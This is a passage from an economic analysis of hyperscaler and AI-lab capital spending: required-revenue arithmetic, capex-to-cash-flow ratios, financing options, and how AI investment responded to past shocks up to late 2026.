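The last factor is the yearly instalment on a one-dollar loan repaid over n years, as with a mortgage. The formula assumes that revenue starts within a year and stays the same every year, and that the equipment is worth nothing at the end.

For example, if capex is $100 billion, the equipment lasts six years, the cost of capital is 10% and the margin is 60%, the annual instalment is $23.0 billion. Dividing that by 0.6 gives required revenue of $38.3 billion a year. The 60% is a guess, but not an unreasonably high one. AWS's operating margin last quarter was 39% after depreciation, so its margin before depreciation must have been higher.

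| Assumption changed | Revenue needed per year for $100 billion of capex |
|---|---|
| None (6 years, 10%, 60% margin) | $38.3 billion |
| Life of 3 years | $67.0 billion |
| Life of 20 years | $19.6 billion |
| Cost of capital of 5% | $32.8 billion |
| Cost of capital of 15% | $44.0 billion |
| Margin of 40% | $57.4 billion |
| Margin of 80% | $28.7 billion |
| 3 years, 15% and 40% margin together | $109.5 billion |

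Asset life and margin affect required revenue most. Halving the life of the chips raises required revenue by 75%, while raising the cost of capital from 10% to 15% adds only 15%, because owners must recover the price of chips so quickly that little interest builds up. For a building with a 20-year life, the same rise in the cost of capital adds 36%. A higher cost of capital therefore discourages building new data-centre shells more than it discourages filling existing ones with chips.

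Constant revenue is a generous assumption. If new chips offer 30% more performance per dollar each year, and rents for old chips fall to match, an old chip earns 23% less each year. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, $100 billion of chips would have to earn $62.4 billion in the first year and only $16.8 billion in the sixth. Most of the return has to come early, so a shock in the first two years after purchase does far more damage than one in the fifth. An extra year of construction before the first revenue raises every figure in the table by the cost of capital (10% in the main case).

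If 65% of capex goes on servers that last six years, as at Alphabet last quarter, and 35% goes on data centres that last 20 years, an illustrative middle value, each $100 billion of capex requires $31.7 billion of additional revenue a year. At that rate, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft need about $232 billion of additional revenue every year to support the roughly $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026. This somewhat overstates the revenue needed from AI, because Amazon's total also includes robots and satellites.

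### The capex-to-cash-flow ratio

A company can use required revenue to judge whether an investment will pay off over its life, and the capex-to-cash-flow ratio to judge whether this year's operating cash flow can cover the spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment while its operations brought in $42.3 billion, a ratio of 1.21 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet had to cover the other $9.1 billion from reserves or outside financing. Companies report the same comparison as free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex and turns negative when the ratio passes 1.

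Amazon's ratio of capex to operating cash flow depends a lot on the period measured. It was 1.79 for the third quarter alone but about 1.25 for the twelve months to September, when operations generated $168.3 billion and capex exceeded that by $42.4 billion. Poleg, in *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow*, adds up four quarters for each company to smooth out seasonal swings. He also notes that the ratio covers all of a company's capex, so it doesn't measure AI spending alone.

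Sources also define capex differently. For Amazon's third quarter, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) gives $75.9 billion, *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.3 billion, and Fitzgerald, who counts finance leases, gives $78.7 billion. The choice of definition hardly changes Amazon's ratio. It matters more for Microsoft, whose reported capex of $45.2 billion includes finance leases, which require little cash at signing.

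Operating cash flow can also fall for reasons unrelated to the strength of the business. Alphabet's fell 13% while its operating profit rose 30%. Much of the difference came from working capital, the money tied up in things like unpaid invoices and inventory. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, partly because Alphabet has begun selling complete systems of its TPU chips and has to build them first. Without this effect, the ratio would have been 0.86. Some of the effect may be temporary, but a growing hardware business will keep needing inventory.

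### Epoch AI's projection and the third-quarter accounts

Epoch AI estimated when capex at the five largest American cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed their operating cash flow. It took quarterly figures for operating cash flow and cash capex, which excludes new finance leases, from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. It then fitted an exponential trend to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Extended forward, the trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026.

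The crossing time follows from the growth rates. If F is today's operating cash flow and C today's capex, the two are equal after t years when

F × 1.23^t = C × 1.70^t

which gives

t = ln(F/C) / ln(1.70/1.23)

With a denominator of 0.324, a company whose cash flow is 1.4 times its capex (an illustrative figure) has 0.336/0.324, or 1.04, years before capex overtakes cash flow. If a shock cuts its cash flow by 20%, F/C falls to 1.12 and the crossing comes after only 0.35 years. Such a shock brings the crossing forward by −ln(0.8)/0.324, or about 0.7 years, whatever the starting ratio, as long as both growth rates stay the same and the company had more than that much time left. Cutting capex by 20% would delay the crossing by the same amount. Slowing capex growth from 70% to 40% a year has a larger effect. Without the shock, the company in the example would then cross after 2.6 years instead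 of 1.04.

Capex overtook cash flow roughly on schedule. Murugaboopathy reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow, the first time in data going back to 2011 that capex exceeded cash flow over the first nine months of a year. In the latest quarter, capex was 1.16 times cash flow, a deficit of $31.8 billion. Together with the nine-month totals, this implies a surplus of about $18 billion in the first half of the year.

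Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with the third-quarter accounts. Oracle's figure is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting the other four companies' figures from the combined deficit.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Capex-to-cash-flow ratio | Crossing projected by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about −$6 billion | above 1 | already crossed |
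| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | 1.79 | about the time of the analysis |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 1.21 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | 1.06 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | below 1 | third quarter of 2028 |

Meta's capex exceeded its cash flow a year earlier than the trend implied. Alphabet's had already done so in the second quarter, three quarters early. Combined capex doubled in the first nine months, compared with the 70% growth implied by the trend, while cash flow grew 29%, slightly above trend. Microsoft had a surplus partly because late deliveries kept its capex below the $50 billion it had expected, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

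Epoch AI had warned that its projection was an extrapolation and did not model returns on the investment. The projected crossing fell between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the starting date used for the cash-flow trend, and seasonal adjustment delayed it by about a quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies other than Oracle still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

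For a long forecast, what happens after capex overtakes cash flow matters more than the exact date. If both trends continued from the third-quarter figures, the quarterly deficit would grow from $32 billion to about $147 billion within a year. If outside funding disappeared instead and the five companies left their reserves untouched, they would have to cut capex by 14% at once, and capex could then grow only as fast as cash flow. With cash flow growing 23% a year and chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, purchases of computing power would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, so a year of baseline growth would take about 1.7 years. The rating agency S&P's forecast falls between these extremes. According to Yicai, S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

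### Ways to pay for the gap

A company with a ratio above 1 is investing more than it currently earns in cash, as a household does when it buys a home. It is insolvent only if it can't meet its debts. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter in which its free cash flow was negative. In calculating that profit, it deducted only $8.4 billion in depreciation, although it spent $51.4 billion on new purchases. Profit therefore looks healthier than cash flow during a build-out. Depreciation will keep rising for years even if capex stops growing, and revenue will have to cover it.

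Shareholders have borne much of the financial strain so far. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, according to Murugaboopathy. That freed $68 billion, but the companies can't make another cut that large because few buybacks remain.

*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta holds over $82 billion in cash and securities. These reserves would last almost ten years if Meta's quarterly deficit stayed at its third-quarter level of $2.1 billion, but only about a year and a half if its capex and cash flow grew at Epoch AI's rates for the whole group. Of the five companies, only Oracle lacks large reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

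Bonds can raise larger sums. Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, and Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes, three times what it needed to cover its deficit. At an illustrative 5% interest rate, Amazon's new debt would cost $2.4 billion a year, a small share of its $168 billion of operating cash flow. The danger comes later, if the expected revenue doesn't arrive and the company has to pay interest while replacing worn-out chips. Borrowing can sustain investment through a weak year, but it leads to larger cuts if revenue stays weak.

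Companies don't have to repay money raised by selling new shares, so share sales suit uncertain investments better than borrowing does. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, under plans to raise $85 billion. But share sales raise the least money when a company needs it most. After a 12.6% fall in its share price, like Alphabet's in October, a company must sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

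Leases move the cost of data centres into later years. Meta has agreed to pay a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas, according to Fitzgerald. Other investors put up the remaining $33 billion, which is not counted in Meta's capex or its ratio. Alphabet has committed $924 billion to future purchases and a further $152 billion to leases that have not started and other obligations. Together these commitments equal about two years of its revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that some of them run beyond 2031. They protect Alphabet's suppliers from a sudden cut in spending, but leave Alphabet less room to respond if its revenue falls.

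Chipmakers also finance their customers. In 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy about a tenth of its shares for a penny each. The practice has since spread to the richest buyers. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to raise $95 billion.

If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the supplier's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make, the supplier gets a stake priced at $10 billion for $3 billion of goods. The customer gets chips that a bank might not have financed. If demand then falls, the supplier's sales and the value of its stake fall in the same year, so it has less money to invest just when its customers need more. Supplier finance therefore steadies investment during small, local shocks but makes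 it more fragile when a shock hits the whole industry.

A company's financing choices can limit its capex well before it is in trouble. According to CNA, Oracle expects its capex to peak this fiscal year and next, and has promised to keep any new fundraising for AI to $20 billion at most until the end of fiscal 2030.

### Laboratories that depend on outside money

The capex-to-cash-flow ratio is not useful for a laboratory that loses money. The laboratory's operating cash flow is negative, and because it rents most of its chips, much of its compute spending is an operating cost rather than capex. The relevant measure is its runway, the time until its cash runs out.

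Suppose a laboratory has $40 billion of revenue a year, $60 billion of costs a year and $60 billion in the bank. It uses up $20 billion a year, so its cash lasts three years. If revenue is 20% lower than planned and contracts fix its costs, it uses up $28 billion a year and its cash lasts 2.1 years. A cloud company with the same shortfall would have to borrow sooner, while the laboratory would have to persuade investors to put in more money right after missing its plan.

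OpenAI has made the largest plans on this basis. In late 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) counts $100 billion from Nvidia and $40 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank towards this, or 10% of the total. The plan equals about 35 years of OpenAI's revenue at its August 2026 rate, compared with two years of revenue for Alphabet's commitments.

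OpenAI's cash burn is less certain. Storm cites projected total losses of $35 billion for 2025 to 2029, which is so small beside $1.4 trillion that the projection must assume revenue pays for nearly everything. He also cites an estimate by the writer Ed Zitron, made with the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on running its models at Microsoft over seven quarters and earned at least $6.8 billion. Storm concludes that OpenAI lost about $5.6 billion. Because the revenue figure is a minimum, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the models is at most that amount, but OpenAI also had other costs. Microsoft said the numbers weren't quite right and declined to elaborate.

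Laboratories pass their funding risk on to the companies that rent them chips. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026). That is about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and some of the money ultimately comes from OpenAI's investors. If they withdrew, Microsoft would lose cash flow and its own crossing would come sooner. Amazon is less exposed, because the seven-year, $38 billion contract it signed with OpenAI in November 2025 is worth about 3% of AWS's current revenue each year.

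### Whether the investment can pay

Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the AI industry can't earn the revenue its planned build-out requires. The consultancy Bain puts that revenue at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and expects the industry to fall $800 billion short. The bank JP Morgan estimates that a 10% return on investment through 2030 would require $650 billion a year in perpetuity. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that OpenAI's plans alone imply revenue of $983 billion in 2030, up from $13 billion in 2025. Storm argues that running costs are rising faster than revenue, that few users pay, and that Chinese competition will push prices down. He concludes that companies will have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete within two or three years.

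These estimates differ largely because of asset life. JP Morgan expects the build-out to cost $5–7 trillion. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves only $150 billion of its $650 billion for electricity, staff and replacing the chips. Replacing the servers every six years would alone cost over $500 billion a year. With the mixture of assets used earlier, the formula gives $1.6 trillion for a $5 trillion build-out and $2.2 trillion for $7 trillion, much closer to Bain's estimate. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion would require $536 billion a year if the chips lasted six years, and Tunguz's figure corresponds to a life of just under three years.

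Storm's evidence on demand is weaker than his evidence on cost. He writes that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay at least $20 a month, and gives their number as about 4 million. But 5% of 800 million is 40 million, and their subscriptions would bring in at least $9.6 billion a year, most of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. This undercuts his claim that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from other AI companies.

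His figures on running costs also support a milder conclusion than his. The price of processing a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) fell about 50-fold between late 2022 and August 2025, while the number of tokens used in a typical business query rose about 100-fold over a slightly longer period. Together, these changes would have roughly doubled the cost of a query, which is bearable if the longer answers are worth twice as much to the customer.

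The opposing case depends on how quickly a data centre earns back its cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three economists at the Bank of Italy, gives the example of a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quote $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one. The economists put the payback period at close to a year, but by their figures it would be five to eight months if the rack were always rented out at the quoted price.

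The true payback period is longer because large customers negotiate discounts and racks are sometimes idle. At half the lowest quoted price and 60% utilization (both illustrative), payback takes two and a half years, which is only just within Storm's two to three years of useful life.

Part of the disagreement is about whose investment has to be profitable. The Bank of Italy calculation covers the owner of the rack, who may rent it to a laboratory that pays with investors' money. As long as investors keep funding the laboratory, the owner can recover the rack's cost in a year even if the laboratory never makes a profit. Storm's concern about money circulating within the industry applies to this rent. The economists also concede his point that replacing chips so often raises capex relative to revenue and holds down free cash flow, even in a fast-growing business.

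Revenue has grown faster since Storm wrote in December 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS grew 39%, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%. Their combined revenue was about $110 billion, 56% more than a year earlier. To raise their annual revenue by Bain's $2 trillion by late 2030, they would have to grow about 53% a year for four years. Few businesses of this size have ever done that, but the rate is slightly below their growth over the past year. Storm's prediction that the industry would turn to large-scale borrowing has been more accurate.

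AWS publishes enough data to compare its actual revenue with the required-revenue formula. Its annual revenue rose by about $52 billion in the year to the third quarter. In the four quarters before that, it spent roughly $137 billion on capex, assuming spending rose steadily between the levels implied by Fitzgerald's growth rates. Each dollar of capex came with about 38 cents of extra annual revenue. The formula requires 32 cents if servers last six years and 50 cents if they last three. The comparison is rough because some of the capex paid for sites that are still under construction and some of the revenue is unrelated to AI.

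By the same arithmetic, AWS's current spending of about $204 billion a year requires $65 billion of additional annual revenue in the coming year, or growth of 35%. Amazon forecasts growth of just over 40%, slightly more than required. If servers last only three years, AWS would need to grow by 56%.

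## How AI investment has responded to actual shocks

Earlier shocks give some idea of whether investment returns to its old path afterwards. After two rounds of funding cuts in the 1970s and 1980s, money for AI took about a decade to return. Telecoms capex was still below its peak two decades after the industry's bust in 2000. Since 2022, by contrast, AI capex has kept growing through almost every shock, but most of these shocks were short and hurt share prices more than revenue or credit.

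### The AI winters

AI funding has collapsed twice, in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Researchers call these busts AI winters.

Governments caused the first shock by cutting funding in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what researchers had promised, and the council withdrew support from AI work at most British universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, moved its money from open-ended research to projects with military uses. In 1974 it ended a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University that had cost about $3 million a year. Funding was still low in 1976 and returned around 1983, when Britain and the United States started large programmes for AI and other advanced computing,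 mainly because Japan had announced one.

The second AI winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines, worth roughly half a billion dollars a year, collapsed. These were specialised computers for running programs written in Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and cheaper general-purpose workstations had caught up with them. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time, and funding for anything called AI stayed scarce into the 1990s.

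No consistent spending series covers these decades, so we cannot tell whether the AI winters were level losses or growth losses. Funding clearly did not catch up quickly after either one, and it came back only when there was a new reason to invest.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, with no visible slowdown during either AI winter. Banks, engineers and later gamers paid for the development of the computers that AI researchers used. AI companies now pay for much of the progress in advanced chips, so a cut in AI funding as long as either winter would probably slow that progress too.

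### The telecoms bust and its fibre

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time that it was only doubling, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. If a company builds for tenfold growth each year and traffic only doubles, 80% of the network is idle after one year and 96% after two. Goswami (2026) estimates in *The AI Investment Cycle* that the companies laid about 80 million miles of cable and that 85–95% of it was unused at the peak.

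The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and investment fell later. US spending on information technology stopped growing at about the time the index peaked, then stayed level for a couple of quarters, according to a 2004 study by Doms cited in Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment*. Telecoms capital spending was only slightly lower after one year but far lower after two, and had fallen by roughly half by 2003. The trade association USTelecom counted $102 billion of investment in 2022, the highest in 21 years but still less than in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation.

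This was a growth loss relative to the boom years, but the boom rested on a false traffic forecast, so much of the gap reflects a baseline that was too high rather than damage from the shock. The same problem would arise with AI if companies turned out to have built for demand that was never going to come.

WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and surviving cable companies lost 90% or more of their value, but the fibre remained useful. By 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that new companies could build businesses that would previously have been too expensive, though the surplus took about a decade to absorb, according to Goswami. With 90% of the fibre idle and traffic doubling every year, traffic growth alone would have used up the spare capacity in 3.3 years. It lasted longer because better equipment at the ends of the cables let each strand carry far more data. Better algorithms could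 prolong a surplus of AI chips in the same way, unless cheaper AI attracted enough extra use to offset the efficiency gains.

### Why idle chips are worth less than idle fibre

Much of the cost of a fibre network is in digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades and can hold new cable later. AI chips lose their value much faster. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a chip left idle for a decade, as long as the fibre took to fill, would lose 93% of its value relative to a new one. Idle chips therefore stay useful only if demand returns within a few years.

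Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that AI data centres are also hard to use for anything else. Their processors are good at mathematics but poor at storage and general computing, and many of the buildings are in remote places with cheap land and power. A reader commented on the article that distance matters little for most uses of language models, because a signal takes less than 100 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start answering. This is a good objection for chatbots, but it doesn't address whether an owner could rent the building to someone outside AI.

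A glut of old chips might not help new competitors. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that start-ups with cheap three-year-old chips could not challenge large companies that can afford the latest ones, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. After the telecoms bust, by contrast, newcomers could buy fibre as good as anyone's.

Some of what companies are buying now will last longer, such as the data centres that account for about a third of Alphabet's technical investment. US utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects that local lines built for data centres would be mostly unnecessary after a crash, but that long-distance transmission lines would be useful whatever happened to AI. AI companies could therefore restart after a long slump with buildings and power in place, but they would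 have to buy most of their chips again.

### Share-price shocks from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia's shares fell by about two thirds between November 2021 and October 2022. Interest rates were rising, demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners had collapsed, and the US government had restricted chip exports to China. Nvidia's data-centre revenue still rose 41% to $15 billion in the financial year to January 2023, and more than tripled to $47.5 billion the following year. Its share price was a poor guide to AI investment because demand had weakened in other parts of the business.

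Meta cut its capex after its shares slumped in 2022. Its advertising revenue had shrunk and its operating cash flow had fallen by about an eighth. Capex fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, then rose to $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025. The increase more than made up for the cut, but it may not have been a recovery from the shock, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the slump, and gave Meta a separate reason to invest.

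The next shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and reported very low training costs. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. Two days later Meta confirmed its spending plan. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced plans well above their 2024 spending, and by June Nvidia's shares were at a record high.

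In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most imports, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 12% in four trading days. He suspended most of the increases on 9 April. US shares did not have another day as good until 23 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Nasdaq falls as Nvidia slides over 7%*. Two days after the suspension, the government exempted servers and chips from the new tariffs. The worst of the shock was over before the companies spending heavily on AI next reported their spending plans, so it hardly tested those plans. Meta raised its planned spending that month, partly because it expected to pay more for hardware.

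The Middle East conflict of 2026 lasted longer, disrupted energy supplies and drove up oil prices. Even so, in July the International Monetary Fund (IMF) kept its forecasts of world growth at 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026) reports that the IMF credited AI investment with cushioning the world economy. AI companies raised their spending plans during the same months.

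The conflict still affected AI investment later, through interest rates. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?* attributes much of the later rise in inflation to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and the rise in bond yields to that inflation. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). By November, analysts considered high rates the main threat to AI financing. July's spending plans were therefore too early a basis for judging the energy shock harmless.

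Share prices also fell several times in 2026 for reasons within the industry. They dropped in June when the chipmaker Broadcom repeated its long-term AI revenue target instead of raising it, and in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model. The Nasdaq lost 3.2% in July, its worst July in 20 years, but technology shares had recovered by 11 August, according to *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026). AI shares fell again in September after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, but chip shares recovered within about a week.

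The table compares capex plans before and after the main shocks. The figures for individual companies come from their own results announcements. The 2026 figures are Fitzgerald's totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

| Shock | Plan for | Before | After | Actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-price falls of 2022 | Meta, 2023 | $34–39 billion | $30–33 billion | $28 billion |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $60–65 billion | $72 billion |
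| Tariffs, April 2025 | Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $64–72 billion | $72 billion |
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Alphabet, 2025 | $75 billion | $75 billion | $91 billion |
| Middle East conflict, 2026 | Four companies, 2026 | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | over $515 billion in nine months |
| Sell-off of July 2026 | Four companies, 2026 | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | over $515 billion in nine months |

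The 2026 totals are not strictly comparable. Fitzgerald counts Microsoft's $170 billion as 2026 spending, while 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* assigns it to the financial year ending in June 2027. The other three companies' planned spending still rose by about 10% between January and July, partly because of higher component prices.

Meta's capex cut for 2023 is the only large one in the table and the only case in which the company's own cash flow had fallen. In the later shocks, share prices fell while cash flow kept growing. This fits the view that capex follows cash flow more closely than it follows share prices, but one company's cut is weak evidence.

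The four shocks from DeepSeek onwards are weak evidence about how a worse one would end. If each had had a one-in-three chance of causing a large cut, there would still have been about a 20% chance that none of them did. They also hit the same few companies during the same boom, so they are not independent trials. There is no comparable AI industry that avoided these shocks, so it is unclear whether spending would have grown even faster without them.

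### Shortages of memory, power and permission

The memory shortage has raised AI spending and reduced how much each dollar buys. SK Hynix, a leading maker of AI memory, increased its revenue by 328%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*. No memory maker can expand its factories that fast, so much of the increase must have come from higher prices. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage prices to add to its capital spending in the first half of 2027.

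A rough calculation shows how higher memory prices affect compute. Suppose, for illustration, that components account for a quarter of what a buyer pays for an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of component costs. If memory doubles in price and the chipmaker passes on only the extra cost, the chip costs 16% more and a fixed budget buys 14% fewer chips. In the example of an industry whose stock of computing power grows 1.7-fold a year, the stock ends the year 7% below its baseline. No recovery can be observed yet.

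Late data centres have delayed some spending without cancelling it. Microsoft expects some of the rented capacity that was delayed in the third quarter of 2026 to arrive in the first half of 2027. If it does, that spending will have caught up within nine months.

Electricity and local opposition are delaying many more projects. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion met local opposition in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers or authorities halted a further $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter.

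*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports a stricter count of at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or refused permission by mid-October. These counts use different definitions, so they can't show a trend. They also give the value of whole projects, which builders would have spent over several years, so $64 billion of halted projects does not mean that capex fell by $64 billion.

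Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, and about 50% of the capacity planned for 2028, Dagens PS reports. If 40% of each year's planned capacity opens exactly one year late, and planned additions grow 1.7-fold a year, actual additions are 60% of this year's plan plus 40% of last year's smaller plan, or about 84% of this year's plan. Additions therefore stay about 16% below plan, which is equivalent to a four-month delay. If half of each year's capacity opens late, the delay is five months. A constant rate of lateness therefore has little effect on a long-run forecast. Projects that never open and delays that lengthen every year have a larger effect.

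In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, NDTV Profit reports. The results made cancellation of data centre projects more likely. Two days later, makers of chips and networking equipment led the largest technology sell-off since the Covid pandemic, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). Sites already under construction are probably safe, so any effect on the compute stock would come in 2028 or later.

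Export rules caused a more abrupt supply shock the same month, when the US government began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Banks then held up billions of dollars of loans, including $6.6 billion for a company whose Malaysian data centres serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. The lenders had the money but no longer knew whether their borrowers could legally get the chips or keep renting them to Chinese customers. While chips are scarce, other countries will probably buy what these borrowers can't, so the loss to the world's compute stock should be smaller than the loss to the region's.

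### The autumn of 2026

The most serious test so far began in October 2026 and is still under way. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, even though the company had just raised its revenue forecast, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). A scandal made the fall worse. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and when he returned on 23 November the shares rose 31% in a day. On 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 index was briefly more than 20% below its recent high, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026).

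The brokerage JM Financial, quoted by NDTV Profit, attributes the fall to borrowing costs, opposition to data centres and doubts about who is financing them. Weak profits were not the cause. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion, and its shares traded at only about 13 times the profit analysts expected for the coming year, the lowest multiple in five years.

This shock differs from the DeepSeek and tariff shocks because most of the large spenders can no longer pay for their investment from cash flow alone. In mid-2025 the five largest American cloud companies were spending about 60% of their operating cash flow on capex, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. By the third quarter of 2026 their combined capex exceeded their combined cash flow, although Microsoft still had a surplus. A fall in share prices, which most of the five could ignore in 2025, now raises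 the cost of investments already announced by all of them except Microsoft.

Lenders have so far distinguished between strong and weak borrowers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that the largest cloud companies had sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had forecast for the full year. The interest they pay above the rate on government bonds rose by about half a percentage point. Sales of securities backed by data centres were 20% lower over the latest three months than a year earlier. Bonds of the chip-rental firm CoreWeave yielded almost 18% in late November, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

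The effect is unequal. Under the formula for required revenue, with chips that last six years and a 60% margin, a rise in the cost of capital from 10% to 10.5% increases the revenue an investment needs by about 1.5%, while a rise from 10% to 18% increases it by a quarter. CoreWeave has said it will not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and will instead borrow against its customers' contracts, Investing News Network reports. This lets it keep building, but only as fast as it can sign contracts with customers whom lenders trust.

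The contracts can fail. Anthropic has a $45 billion agreement with the British company Nscale, and may be able to cancel it if Nscale can't pay for its West Virginia data centre or misses the deadline, 정 reports. Industry executives expect the number of chip-rental firms to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten. Nvidia has become the backer of last resort for some of its customers. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases and agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. An investor warned in CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector concerns* that smaller companies might lose their funding if Nvidia had to reduce its support. Equipment makers also financed their customers before the telecoms bust, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

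A revenue disappointment followed in early December. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* puts the implied year-end target at about $62 billion.

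Two months of data is too little to tell whether this is a pause or a lasting slowdown. OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled in the year to August. If growth returns to that rate, a 20% shortfall delays later targets by about two and a half months. If growth slows to a doubling each year, OpenAI will need almost five years to reach the revenue it would have reached in three at the earlier rate.

AI laboratories could still raise money, but not all on the same terms. OpenAI reduced the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it wanted. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, but that covers only about a sixth of the $750 billion of computing it has agreed to buy by 2030. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and by early December its shares were 45% above their offer price.

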